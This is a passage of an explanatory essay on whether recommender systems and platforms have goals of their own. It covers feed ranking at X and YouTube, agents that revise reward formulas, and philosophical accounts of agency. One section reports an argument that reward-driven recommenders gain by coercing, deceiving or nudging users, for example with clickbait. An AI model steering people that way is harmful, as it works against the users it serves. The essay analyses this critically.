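# Do recommender systems and other engagement-optimised systems have goals of their own?

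## How a recommender works, and what a goal of its own could mean

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user of a service. Early recommenders, such as the GroupLens system of 1994, filtered material for people with too much to read. Today recommenders choose most of what people see on YouTube, Netflix or X, and companies tune them largely for engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, watch time and return visits.

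Hardly anyone disputes that social media feeds are optimised for engagement. Ziv Epstein, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote a study of X's feed, told 404 Media (2026) that its algorithm, "like a lot of these social media algorithms, is optimized for engagement". The dispute is over whether such a system can have a goal of its own. On one view, a feed is a sorting procedure that carries out its owners' wishes, and talk of what "the algorithm wants" is shorthand for what a company wants. On another, an optimising process that runs over billions of interactions and keeps revising itself can come to pursue something that nobody asked for. Some writers go further and count the whole platform, including its users, as an agent. Much of the disagreement comes from people using "system", "goal" and "its own" to mean different things, so it helps to look first at how a recommender works.

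### From millions of posts to one feed

According to *TGR* (2026), a technical paper on industrial recommenders, companies have for about a decade built these systems as a cascade of four stages: retrieval, pre-ranking, ranking and reranking. The early stages use little computation per item to narrow down a huge stock of items, and the later stages use more on each of the few that remain.

The "For You" feed of X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because X (2026) has published code for it and a description. When someone opens the app, the software loads their recent engagement history and the list of accounts they follow. It then fetches stored recent posts from those accounts and searches everyone else's posts for more candidates. One neural network turns the user's history into a vector (a list of numbers), and a second turns each post into a vector. The search returns the posts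 whose vectors have the largest dot product with the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked accounts or with muted keywords.

Prediction comes next. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, takes the user's history and the remaining candidates and outputs fifteen probabilities for each post. Most concern welcome actions, such as a like, a reply, a repost, a share, a video view or a decision to follow the author. Four concern unwelcome ones: "not interested", block, mute and report. The network evaluates every post against the user alone, so one candidate cannot affect another's score. A simple formula then combines the probabilities:

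$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$

Likes and shares carry positive weights $w_i$, while blocks and reports carry negative ones. The software lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from outside the user's network, and sorts the list. It then keeps the highest-scoring posts and does a final check for spam, violence and deleted posts.

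An example with invented numbers shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a like counts 1, a reply 5 and a block −40. Post A has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of a block, so it scores 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.13. Post B is more provocative, with a 4% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block. It scores 0.04 + 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.20 and ranks first. If the weight of a reply is cut from 5 to 2, Post A scores 0.10 and Post B scores 0.08, so the order flips even though the network's predictions haven't changed.

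X calls its predictor "Grok-based", after the company's chatbot. *Phoenix*, the documentation of that component, explains that the engineers took the core architecture from the Grok-1 language model and gave it different inputs. The ranker works from a record of who did what to which post, not from a chatbot's assessment of each one. The design has still changed substantially since 2023, when, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, engineers defined hundreds of features by hand, such as whether a post contained an image or how many followers its author had. X says it has since removed all of them.

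Other recommenders use language models directly. *PLUM* (2025) describes how YouTube adapted a pre-trained language model to retrieve candidates, leaving ranking for later work, and *GenRec* (2026) presents a Netflix ranker built on a large language model. Several of the systems that *TGR* compares merge retrieval and ranking into one generative model, which outputs recommended items one after another, much as a chatbot outputs words. *MetaStrategy* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, which keeps the existing ranker and adds a small language model (0.8 billion parameters). For each request, this model generates settings that adjust several ranking modules together. It therefore sets part of the trade-off that engineers would otherwise fix in one global formula.

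### Logging, retraining and testing

Once the feed is on the screen, the service logs what the user does with it. Engineers retrain the model on those logs. Before a new version replaces the old one, they usually run an A/B test, in which some users get the new version, others keep the old one, and the company compares its metrics for the two groups. Such tests may last from a few weeks to several months (Jannach, 2022, *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*).

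Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, set out YouTube's version of this as two nested problems. The inner one is training:

$\theta^*(\Phi) = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{proxy}}(\mathcal{D}; \theta, \Phi)$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ stands for the logs, $\theta$ for the numbers inside the ranking model, and $\Phi$ for the configuration around it, including the definition of the reward that the model learns to predict. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{proxy}}$ measures the model's error. The outer problem is to find the best configuration:

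$\Phi^* = \arg\max_\Phi \mathcal{M}(\theta^*(\Phi))$

subject to limits such as training cost. $\mathcal{M}$ stands for what Google calls its "north star" metrics, which only live use reveals, after days or weeks.

An objective function is the quantity that training or tuning is set up to increase, or to reduce if it measures error. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that engineers optimise in place of what they actually want. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the two will improve together, and that a model can improve on a badly defined reward while users become less satisfied.

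The two companies' models also differ in what they learn to do. X's network predicts single actions, while YouTube's uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to maximise reward accumulated over time. It estimates the long-term value of a ranking from the user's behaviour over a session. This difference matters when asking whether a recommender steers its users. Training a network only to predict the next action doesn't reward it for changing what the user does afterwards, but training it on accumulated reward can, within the period the reward covers.

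The remaining term, optimisation pressure, is how strongly and how widely a process searches for options that score higher on its objective. It has risen steeply at YouTube, where agents built on Google's Gemini models now do much of the engineering. These agents are language models that can run queries, write code and launch training jobs. One agent proposes changes and tests them on logged data. Another ranks the proposals, gives live traffic to the most promising and ends the experiments that fall behind. Human engineers used to run one to ten experiments a week, and the agents run on the order of a hundred. The search is also wider, because the agents can write new logic, while older automatic tuning could only adjust numbers within a fixed set of options. *RecHarness* (2026) lists several closed loops of this type besides YouTube's.

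### Where people choose and where software does

On X, people set the weights, or at least the rules for them. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* disputes Elon Musk's description of the feed as purely AI, saying that the model interprets signals but human rules still direct it. X's documentation from May 2026 shows which weights are positive and which are negative, but not their sizes. A much larger release in August included the parameters that weigh the signals, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, but X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules.

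YouTube divides the choices between people and software differently. People choose the north star metrics and write them into the software agents' instructions in order of importance, along with guardrails such as a cap on how far another metric may rise. They also supply the first research idea and review the results at the end. In between, the agents make many of the choices, which can include the reward itself. In one case an agent analysed user logs, picked out a signal of whether the user was actively engaging with content on the site, and multiplied the existing reward formula by a new factor built from that signal. In the live test, the main metric for that part of YouTube rose by 0.17% and the site-wide metric by 0.05%. Both gains were small but statistically significant.

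Wang and colleagues write that this ability allows the agent to "redefine the business logic of success". That seems too strong, because people kept $\mathcal{M}$ fixed and the agent revised only the proxy meant to serve it. People now choose the metrics used to judge the reward, rather than the reward itself. Outsiders also can't easily tell what rose by 0.17%, because Google does not name the metric. The target is described as long-term user satisfaction in some passages and as "north star business metrics" in others, and these need not be the same.

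### What might have the goal

The narrowest system that might have a goal is the ranking model, the trained predictor and scoring rule that order items at a given moment. Between updates it is a fixed function, so the same user history and candidate items produce the same scores. Any goal it has must be somewhere in that function, and a sceptic can fairly say that the function only predicts and sorts.

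The learning loop is the ranking model together with the logging, retraining and experiments that keep changing it. It is harder to deny that the loop has goals of its own, because it responds to consequences. A version that raises return visits passes its test even if no engineer knows why it raises them. But where people review launches, they are part of the loop, which weakens any claim that its direction belongs to the software.

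The widest system is the platform, which includes the learning loop and the company, users, creators and advertisers around it. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz of Google Research argue in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) that designers have to work at this scale, because creators decide what to make partly in response to what the recommender rewards. They add that most recommenders in practice optimise each user's recommendations separately and short-sightedly, and that few large platforms, if any, optimise across the whole ecosystem. If that still holds, a goal of the platform as a whole would have to come from the company's management or from the way the parts interact, rather than from an objective function written for the platform.

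### Whose goal it would be

In an example from Jannach, a hotel booking site earns a commission on each room, so it may rank slightly more expensive hotels higher even though the guest wants somewhere cheap and central. The ranking then serves the owners' goal rather than the guest's, but this is not a goal of the recommender's own.

A news site's recommender might learn that clickbait headlines attract clicks. The click rate goes up, but the articles disappoint readers, who stop trusting the recommendations. If the owners wanted loyal readers, the system is now serving a goal other than the one its owners and engineers intended. Someone else, such as the headline writer, may still want those clicks.

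On the strongest reading of "its own", a system's goal is one that no person involved holds, whether owner, engineer, user, creator or advertiser. Suppose that creators on a video site pad their videos because the ranking rewards watch time. Viewers dislike the padding, creators find it tedious and the company pays to store it, yet it keeps growing. The padding is nobody's aim, but it does not follow that it is the system's aim. Nobody aims at a traffic jam either, and few people would call it the motorway's goal. Before calling a regular outcome a goal, one would at least want to see the system reach it by another route when the first is blocked.

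A goal that nobody holds is automatically neither the users' goal nor the intended one, while the reverse does not follow. With three candidates for having the goal and three senses of "its own", the original question becomes nine:

| | Not the users' goal | Not the intended goal | Nobody's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ranking model** | Does its ordering serve something that users do not want? | Has it learned to favour something that its engineers did not specify? | Does it steer towards an outcome that no person wants? |
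| **Learning loop** | Do retraining and testing keep versions that score well at users' expense? | Do they push towards something that the people who chose the metrics did not have in mind? | Do they home in on a target that no engineer, owner or user holds? |
| **Platform** | Does the whole, company included, work towards something that users do not want? | Does it work towards something that its management does not want? | Does it pursue an objective that none of its members has? |

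These questions differ greatly in difficulty. It is close to common knowledge that a company pursues revenue its users do not care about, but this gives us no information about the right-hand column. An answer for one row also does not carry over to the next. For example, a loop might favour habit-forming feeds even if no ranking model in its history represents habits.

### What the user's goal is

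The left-hand column has its own complication, because "what users want" can mean at least three things: what they click on and watch (behaviour), what they say they want when they stop to consider it (reflective preference), and what is in fact good for them (welfare). If someone watches short videos until two in the morning, their behaviour suggests that they wanted to keep watching. At breakfast, the same person may say they would rather have stopped at midnight. The lost sleep may also affect their welfare more or less than they think.

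Most of the data companies have is about behaviour. Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, objects that a log of interactions shows what a person did but not why, and that many users may not know exactly what they need. Even perfect prediction would not show what is useful to a person. Jannach gives the example of recommending the next Star Wars film to a Star Wars fan. The prediction is almost certainly right, but the recommendation has almost no value because the fan already knows about the film. Boutilier and colleagues treat a user's predicted affinity for an item as the user's utility, but only to keep a first model simple. They then drop the assumption, arguing that people get value from a long relationship with a service rather than from one item at a time.

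YouTube's engineers can choose from around a hundred signals and combinations of signals to approximate satisfaction, including watch time, retention and survey responses. Surveys come closer than clicks to measuring what people prefer on reflection, but none of the signals that Wang and colleagues name measures welfare. So a company can truthfully say that its feed gives people what they choose, even if critics are right that people wish they had not chosen it.

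## The argument that platforms are agents with goals

The computer scientist Nello Cristianini, the philosopher James Ladyman and their colleagues made the fullest case for treating a whole platform as an agent. Cristianini and Ladyman were both at the University of Bristol at the time. The group began with a narrower argument about software in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018), which examined programs whose reward depends on what a user does.

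They describe a cycle. The program picks an action, such as which videos to show. The user clicks or leaves, and this response fixes the program's reward and also gives it information about the user. The program then updates its model and goes round again. Burr and colleagues describe each choice with the standard formula for expected utility. For each available action $a$ in the current state $s_i$, the program estimates the probability of every state $s_j$ that might follow, multiplies it by the value $U$ of that outcome, and adds up the results:

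$EU(a, s_i) = \sum_j P(s_j \mid a, s_i)\, U(a, s_j)$

It takes the action with the highest total. X's ranking formula works almost exactly this way. The network supplies the probabilities, and the weights on likes, replies and blocks serve as $U$.

The program's reward depends on what the user does, so it gains by steering the user. It can coerce, for example with an advert that can't be skipped, or deceive, as clickbait does. It can trade, offering something the user values in return for a click. It can also nudge, using people's predictable biases to their benefit or harm. Over time, repeated exposure may change what users believe or value, and Burr and colleagues count behavioural addiction as a change in value.

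Much of this may go against the user's interests, but the goal still comes from people. Burr and colleagues write that the designer selects the utility function and keeps it fixed, and that it usually reflects the developer's goals. YouTube is a partial exception, since software agents there can rewrite the reward. They also warn that engineers often confuse click rate with relevance to the user, but even then a person chose to optimise for clicks.

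### From the program to the platform

Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman (2021), in *The social turn of artificial intelligence*, moved the boundary of the agent outwards to take in the users. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent is any system that can choose among several actions, where at least one variable in its environment depends on the choice. Organisms, artefacts and organisations can all qualify.
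2. An agent is autonomous if its own internal states and processes determine its choices, in a way that depends on its present and past interactions with the environment. If an outside controller makes the choices, the agent is "heteronomous".
3. An autonomous agent is teleological, or goal-driven, if one can model it as choosing by expected utility. It need not choose well. It only has to do better than random, on average, at achieving some outcome, and one can then think of that outcome as its goal.
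4. A social machine is a machine in which some of the parts are people, who interact through a standard interface that can limit what they do.
5. A recommender together with its users is a social machine. It is autonomous, because it makes each recommendation in the light of past interactions, and it does better than random at producing engagement.
6. A recommender platform is therefore an agent with a goal.
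7. The people inside a social machine may have quite different goals, and may not know that they are part of one. The machine's goal therefore need not match theirs.

Cristianini and colleagues' main illustration is the ESP game, an online guessing game that pairs up strangers at random and shows both of them the same picture. The players can't communicate, and they score when they give the same label, so each does best by typing the most likely word for the picture. People come to play a game, and their play also produces a large collection of accurate image labels. The researchers report that 5,000 people can label more than 400 million images in a month. They must be assuming non-stop play, because each of the 2,500 pairs would have to label nearly four images a minute, day and night.

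The game does show that a system's overall effect can differ from what its participants want. It is much weaker evidence for a goal that nobody holds, because its designers, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish, built it to get images labelled. Cristianini and colleagues say that the drift towards better labels emerges from the game's structure, but the designers chose that structure for this purpose. The eBay example has the same weakness. An auction finds the person willing to pay most, even though every bidder would rather hide how much they would pay. But eBay's auctions rely on mechanism design, the branch of game theory that works out rules under which self-interested players bring about a result that someone else has chosen.

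### Does a platform choose for itself?

The first two premises use "choose" in a very weak sense. In *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, an earlier version of the argument, Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo count thermostats and automatic doors as autonomous agents, but class an assembly-line worker who follows precise instructions as heteronomous. A recommender easily qualifies as autonomous by this standard.

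Choosing one's actions is also different from choosing one's goals, as Cristianini and colleagues acknowledge, so a system that picks its own actions may still be working towards someone else's goal. They give the example of American eels, which all migrate to the Sargasso Sea although each eel responds to its own situation on the way. In their view, an outsider can set an agent's goal without making the agent less autonomous. They therefore treat recommenders differently from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a service on which customers specify small tasks, such as tagging photos, for people to do. Nobody at YouTube picks tonight's videos for a particular viewer.

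The boundary of the machine creates a further difficulty. Cristianini and colleagues mostly describe it as the algorithm plus its users, with the designers outside. If so, the staff at X who set the weights are outside controllers, and so are the staff at YouTube who choose the metrics. Moving the boundary to include the company removes the outside controller, but then the goal may simply be the management's. (Whether a company can have goals that none of its members holds is a question for theories of group agency.)

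Cristianini and colleagues could answer that companies have less control than this implies. Executives may want to keep outrageous material off a social network, for instance, but there is no general method for turning a wish about the whole system into incentives for millions of users. This is a fair point about control, but it doesn't show that the platform has a goal, since farmers can't control the weather either and the weather has no goals.

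### Better than random at what?

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is easy to satisfy. Suppose that a user watches for 10 minutes when videos are chosen at random and for 40 minutes when the feed is ranked. The ranked feed does better than random at raising watch time, but also at draining the phone's battery, using up mobile data and delaying bedtime. Taken literally, the definition makes all of these outcomes goals of the system, along with anything else that rises with watch time.

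A defender can tighten the definition by looking at cases where one outcome varies while the other stays the same. Suppose two videos would each hold the user for eight minutes, but one drains the battery faster because of its higher resolution. If the feed is no more likely to show that one, battery drain doesn't help explain its choices. This revision relies on the part of the definition about expected utility, which mathematical versions of the idea make precise, and drops the claim that any outcome produced more often than chance would predict counts as a goal.

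Cristianini and colleagues take the word "purposeful" from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The paper calls behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal, a sentence Cristianini and colleagues quote. But Rosenblueth and colleagues thought this definition "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", and they said more about what a goal is.

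"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. By this definition, a clock's movement is orderly but not purposeful, because it is not directed towards a final condition, even though the clock's maker had a purpose. A target-seeking torpedo does behave purposefully. The paper reserves the term "teleological" for behaviour under negative feedback, where the gap between the present state and the goal controls what the machine does next.

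By this standard, a feed that maximises watch time looks more like the clock than the torpedo, because it has no target amount of watch time to reach. Much of what worries critics is positive feedback, which amplifies a change instead of correcting it. Burr and colleagues give the example of a recommended video that leaves the viewer wanting another. Recommenders also use negative feedback, most clearly in training, which reduces the model's prediction errors. The 1943 definition would therefore make accurate prediction a recommender's most obvious goal, but that is not the goal in dispute. Cristianini and colleagues avoid this result by counting both maximising a quantity and keeping one steady as pursuing a goal. That seems right, because someone who wants to be as rich as possible has a goal.

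Cybernetics offers a more useful test, which is whether a system resists disturbance. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* defines goals as states that a system tries to achieve and maintain "in spite of obstacles or perturbations". The ESP game, as Cristianini and colleagues describe it, would do badly on this test. If players agreed on a forum to type "the" for every picture, they would score highly but the labels would be worthless, and the designers would have to intervene. A recommender's learning loop could do better, because if viewers tire of one type of video and watch time falls, retraining can shift the recommendations to another type that keeps them watching. A ranking model that nobody retrains cannot recover in this way.

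The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives a more principled reason for accepting a generous definition of goals. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. We can work from its physics, from its design, or from the intentional stance, which means treating it as having beliefs and goals and asking what it would be rational for it to do. People playing chess against a computer usually take the intentional stance. They can expect the program to capture an undefended queen without knowing anything about its code. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and well does have beliefs and goals, and there is no further fact to discover. He excludes a lectern, because saying that it wants to stay where it is predicts nothing that we couldn't predict already. The claim that a feed wants to drain batteries fails for a similar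 reason, since the claim that it wants watch time predicts everything the battery claim does and more.

The intentional stance works on feeds. A video creator who assumes that YouTube "wants" watch time can guess, without seeing any code, that a cliffhanger will help. But assuming that the company wants revenue leads to the same guess. A case such as a gripping video that embarrasses the company could distinguish the two assumptions. If the feed keeps promoting the video until staff intervene, attributing separate goals to the feed and the company predicts events better than attributing a single goal to both. Even then, the feed's goal might be an instruction that the company gave it and now regrets.

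### Beer's slogan and its critics

Cristianini and colleagues define an agent's "telos", or purpose, as the net effect of its choices. They base this on a slogan of the British management cybernetician Stafford Beer, "the purpose of a system is what it does". In *What is cybernetics?* (2002), Beer recommended the slogan as a better starting point than assumptions about good intentions. Elsewhere, in a line quoted by Quality Digest, he wrote that a good observer "will impute the purpose of the system from its actions". Beer once concluded from the poor train service near his home in west Wales that the purpose of the railway network was to discourage him from travelling by rail. He used such absurd examples to illustrate that the observer supplies the purpose, as the word "impute" suggests. If so, the slogan can't be used to show that a purpose belongs to the system itself.

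Other writers use the slogan more strongly. Anil Dash (2024), in *Systems*, says that it is very useful to assume that a system's outputs are "precisely what it was designed to do". In April 2025, Scott Alexander attacked the slogan on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with a list of counterexamples. A cancer hospital may cure two-thirds of its patients, but its purpose is to cure as many as it can. New York's buses emit billions of pounds of carbon dioxide, but their purpose is to carry passengers. The slogan doesn't allow for a system that falls short of its purpose, as the hospital does, or has side effects, as the buses do.

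Aashish Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes*, replied that inferring purpose from behaviour is often a useful heuristic. Alexander partly agrees in his Astral Codex Ten follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, saying that if people leave a failing system unchanged, one should consider whether it serves a hidden purpose. But he wants a claim about a system's purpose to make predictions. A hospital would eventually adopt a cheap and easy policy that raised its cure rate, and it would sack anyone who proposed bringing the rate back down to 66%. Both reactions are predictable if the hospital's purpose is to cure as many patients as possible, but neither is if its purpose is to cure 66% of them.

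Jared Peterson, a commenter, gives the best reply in that exchange, drawing on the systems theorist Donella Meadows. He says some systems adapt when people push against them and continue towards the same result, even if nobody intended it. Alexander concedes that talk of purpose makes sense for "an un-designed system with no humans in it". This restriction seems too narrow, since a platform with designers and users might also keep returning to a result that none of them wants. But people make the evidence harder to interpret. If engineers undo a change because revenue fell, people who wanted the platform to return to its old course have put it back there.

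Peterson's reply and Alexander's prediction test both call for evidence of what happens after someone intervenes. Suppose a company removes angry political posts from its feed and engagement falls. If the learning loop then recovers the lost engagement with celebrity gossip, that suggests engagement is the goal and anger is one way to get it. If angry posts return in a new form, even when calmer ones would keep users just as engaged, the case that anger is a goal is stronger.

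Another commenter, Leah Libresco Sargeant, suggests asking whether a system would gladly switch to producing the good effect without the bad one. Alexander objects that a system's members may disagree. A charity's board and donors might be happy to stop paying its chief executive, but the chief executive would not be. The same difficulty arises for a platform if its safety team would switch but its advertising team would not. It is less serious for a learning loop with a fixed metric and no human veto, because any version that scores higher replaces the old one.

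### Set from outside, or intended by nobody?

Cristianini and colleagues give two accounts of where a platform's goal comes from. When they introduce recommenders, they say the system pursues "an externally set goal", perhaps more traffic and advertising revenue, and chooses for itself how to reach it. In their conclusion, they describe the goals as "the emergent goals of the overall system", which belong to neither the designers nor the participants and may drift as new participants join.

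A single goal can't be both intended and unintended by the designers at the same time. The two accounts could both be true if they apply to different systems, with engineers setting a goal for the recommender and the larger system, which includes users, developing another. They could also apply to different times, if a goal that engineers set at launch later drifts. Or the platform could have many goals at once, some set and some emergent. The better-than-random test allows this, but it would also count battery drain as one of the emergent goals.

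The first two readings are coherent, and either would be an important finding if established. Establishing one would require identifying a specific outcome, other than the metric the company set, that the platform restores after a disturbance. Cristianini and colleagues list emergent phenomena, including echo chambers, price inflation and "reputation bubbles", that they describe as difficult or impossible to model in advance, but they do not show that a platform restores them when someone interferes. Elsewhere in the conclusion they say only that the goals are "not necessarily set by their designers". This claim is much easier to defend, because it requires only that such a goal be possible.

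### Stricter accounts of a goal

Some philosophers tie goals and functions to the reason a behaviour occurs. In *Teleological Explanations* (1976), Larry Wright held that a system does something for the sake of a goal if the behaviour tends to bring the goal about and occurs because it tends to do so. The second condition rules out battery drain as a goal, since draining the battery is not why a feed shows a video. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), grounded functions in a history of copying. We have hearts because our ancestors' hearts pumped blood, so pumping is the heart's function and making a thumping noise is not. Unlike Beer's slogan, her account also allows that a thing can fail to perform its function. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, though most never do.

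A learning loop fits this account well. Developers use A/B tests to keep the versions that score higher on a metric, and later versions inherit much of their code and training method from those survivors. On this account, the function of a surviving version is to raise the metric. That goal is usually one that people chose, because they chose the metric.

Identifying a function that nobody chose requires separating what a test selects for from what merely accompanies it. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the difference with a child's toy that sorts balls through smaller and smaller holes. Only green balls reach the bottom because the smallest balls happen to be green, but the toy selects for size, not colour. Suppose a feed with angrier posts wins a test of return visits. If the anger itself brings people back, it is part of how the feed raises return visits, as contraction is part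 of how a heart pumps. If angry posts just happen to be shorter, and people come back for short posts, the anger is incidental, like the colour of the balls. The test result alone could not distinguish these cases, but an experiment that varied anger and length separately could.

Whole platforms fit less well, because there are few of them and they don't reproduce. Companies do copy each other's features, as Instagram and YouTube did when they added short-video feeds after TikTok's success. But managers choose what to copy with a purpose in mind.

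Representational accounts require something inside the system that stands for the goal and guides its choices. Someone looking for their keys has the keys in mind, which explains both where they look and when they stop. X's ranker partly meets this requirement, since its weights stand for which reactions count as good and guide the order of the feed, but people set those weights. In the ESP game, the players think about each other's guesses and the software checks for matches, so nothing in the game has to stand for accurate labelling. On this view, labelling was the goal of von Ahn and Dabbish rather than of the game, however reliably the game produces labels. Large neural networks are harder to judge, because training might produce an internal stand-in for some outcome that no engineer specified, and finding it would require examining the trained network.

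Patrick Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that reinforcement learning produces agents and that supervised learning, which trains a system on examples with known answers, does not. Both types of system learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs, which is enough for agency by the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's instrumental value, meaning what the output leads to. Systems trained this way can exploit the effect of one output on later inputs. By this test, YouTube's reinforcement learner would be an agent but X's ranker, whose training is supervised, would not, even if their feeds looked alike to users.

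John Searle set a stricter standard than any of these accounts. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he contrasted "I am thirsty", which reports a real mental state, with "my lawn is thirsty", which describes the lawn as if it had one. He put words in a separate class because their meaning is real but comes from the people who use them. By this standard, a feed wants watch time only in the sense that a lawn is thirsty. Its objective function is about watch time because engineers gave it that meaning, and the real goals belong to people. Searle argued that without this distinction everything would have a mind, since even a falling stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth.

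Dennett would reply, as he did about the lectern, that attributing desires to the stone adds nothing to what physics already predicts. Cristianini and colleagues avoid Searle's objection by defining intelligence as a type of behaviour, so they never claim that a platform has goals in his sense. Searle's distinction also creates a problem for anyone who wants to regulate platforms, because it puts YouTube in the same class as the stone, even though a learning loop, unlike a stone, might find a way round a new rule.

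## Objectives that no member of a group holds

The best-known theory of how a group could have attitudes that none of its members has comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in their book *Group Agency* (2011). By a group agent they mean an organised group that forms and acts on attitudes of its own. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions that anything must meet to count as an agent:

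1. It has representational states, which encode how things are (its "beliefs").
2. It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its "desires" or "goals").
3. It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

A person meets all three conditions if they believe there is tea in the kitchen, want some and walk there. None of the conditions requires a brain, and List thinks companies, courts, universities and states can meet them. People who happen to be walking down a street do not qualify as a group. Workers on strike don't either, because the individual workers are still the ones acting, even if they share an intention.

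A sceptic will say that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is shorthand for what its managers or shareholders intend. List replies that social scientists cannot explain the behaviour of firms and states without attributing goals to them. If we need to attribute a property to something to explain its behaviour, he argues, we have a provisional reason to think the property is real, as we do with gravity. The argument is weakest in its claim that we need to do this, because if the members' own attitudes explain everything the group does, the group's attitudes are only a convenience. Defenders of group agency therefore look for cases where a group's attitudes differ from those of its members.

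### Three managers and a launch

Suppose three managers at a video company are considering a change to how it ranks videos. They agree to launch it if and only if three claims are true: people will return more often (P), reports of harmful videos will not rise (Q), and the servers can handle the load (R).

| | P | Q | R | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Manager 1** | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Manager 2** | yes | no | yes | no |
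| **Manager 3** | no | yes | yes | no |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the managers vote on the launch itself, it fails by three votes to none. If they vote on each claim and let those results decide the launch, each claim wins two to one and the change goes ahead, although every manager opposes it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Pettit points out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that the ideal of deciding by reasoned debate doesn't tell a group which procedure to use. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) gives a version in which three employees vote on whether to accept a pay sacrifice.

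A result that everyone opposes requires at least three claims. With two claims and an odd number of voters, if everyone rejects at least one claim, a majority must reject the same claim, and the launch fails.

The problem extends beyond majority voting. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if members may hold any consistent combination of views, all votes count equally, and the group settles every proposition by the same rule. To guarantee consistency, a group has to relax one of these conditions, for example by voting on the claims and deducing the conclusion. Its view on the launch then depends on its members' views on P, Q and R, and can differ from every member's view on the launch.

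A group can therefore hold an attitude that none of its members holds, but this does not show that the group wants anything. The three managers voted on factual claims, and the only thing resembling a goal is the rule they all accept for deciding from those claims whether to launch. A spreadsheet could apply that rule to the nine votes and print "launch", and nobody would say the spreadsheet wanted anything.

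The result is also fragile, because any one of the managers can stop the launch with a single insincere vote. Manager 1, for example, can vote no on P, against their real opinion, and P then loses two to one. The unwanted launch goes ahead only if all three care more about voting honestly than about the outcome, or don't foresee it.

Both weaknesses can be partly repaired. If the claims are about values, such as "growth abroad matters more than profit this year", the same arithmetic can commit a company to an objective that no manager favours. And if the managers approve P in January, Q in March and R in June, they may not notice what the votes together commit them to. Pettit has argued that groups which try to stay consistent over time will sometimes find that past decisions commit them to something most members now reject. But to have the adopted objective as a goal, the company would also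 have to keep working towards it, and change its methods when they failed, while its managers still disagreed with it.

### From the committee to the company and its users

A typical company meets List's conditions fairly easily. Its forecasts and accounts function as beliefs, because staff rely on them when acting for the company, whatever their private views. Its targets and launch criteria function as goals, and it acts when its staff sign contracts or release code. A product manager may think watch time is a silly metric and still reject a change for lowering it. If every manager privately felt this way but assumed that the others believed in the metric, the company would pursue an objective that none of them held as their own. This seems a more realistic way for such an objective to arise than the vote. The managers would still accept the objective as part of their jobs, though, so nobody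 holds it only if accepting a goal in a role doesn't count as holding it.

The case is weaker when users are included in the group. Viewers take no part in forming the platform's forecasts or targets. The states that could serve as the larger group's beliefs and goals are the recommender's predictions and the company's metrics, which the company already has. Attributing a further goal to the whole group also explains very little. Creators who pad their videos do so because they want income and the ranking rewards watch time. The social-machine argument reaches a different conclusion because its criteria for agency are weaker. Wikipedia's editors, who argue over policies and then enforce them, come closer to meeting List's conditions than YouTube's viewers do.

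List also suggests that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence (AI) that runs on social rather than electronic hardware, with procedures such as voting rules as its software. He expects the boundary between the two to blur as technology augments social systems. A company that runs a learning loop is already a mixture of both. Philosophers have started to discuss such mixtures. The programme for the 2025 University of Oxford workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* includes a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a mixed human-AI group agent can be blameworthy.

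A group's attitudes depend entirely on its members' attitudes, so List needs the impossibility results to show that the group's attitudes don't simply reduce to theirs. An AI system's states don't depend on people's attitudes in this way. Engineers cause those states, but they are not parts of the system as managers are parts of a committee. Nobody at X has an opinion on how likely a particular user is to like a particular post, yet the ranking model contains an estimate. It is therefore easy to find a state of the software that no person shares, but hard to show that the state is a goal.

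List is stricter than Dennett on this point. List thinks that if we can predict a system well from the intentional stance, that is good evidence that it is an agent, but that being an agent means having the right states. Others doubt that we need to talk about group agents at all. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's account with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals coordinate their intentions, and asks whether groups really exist.

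### What a market maximises

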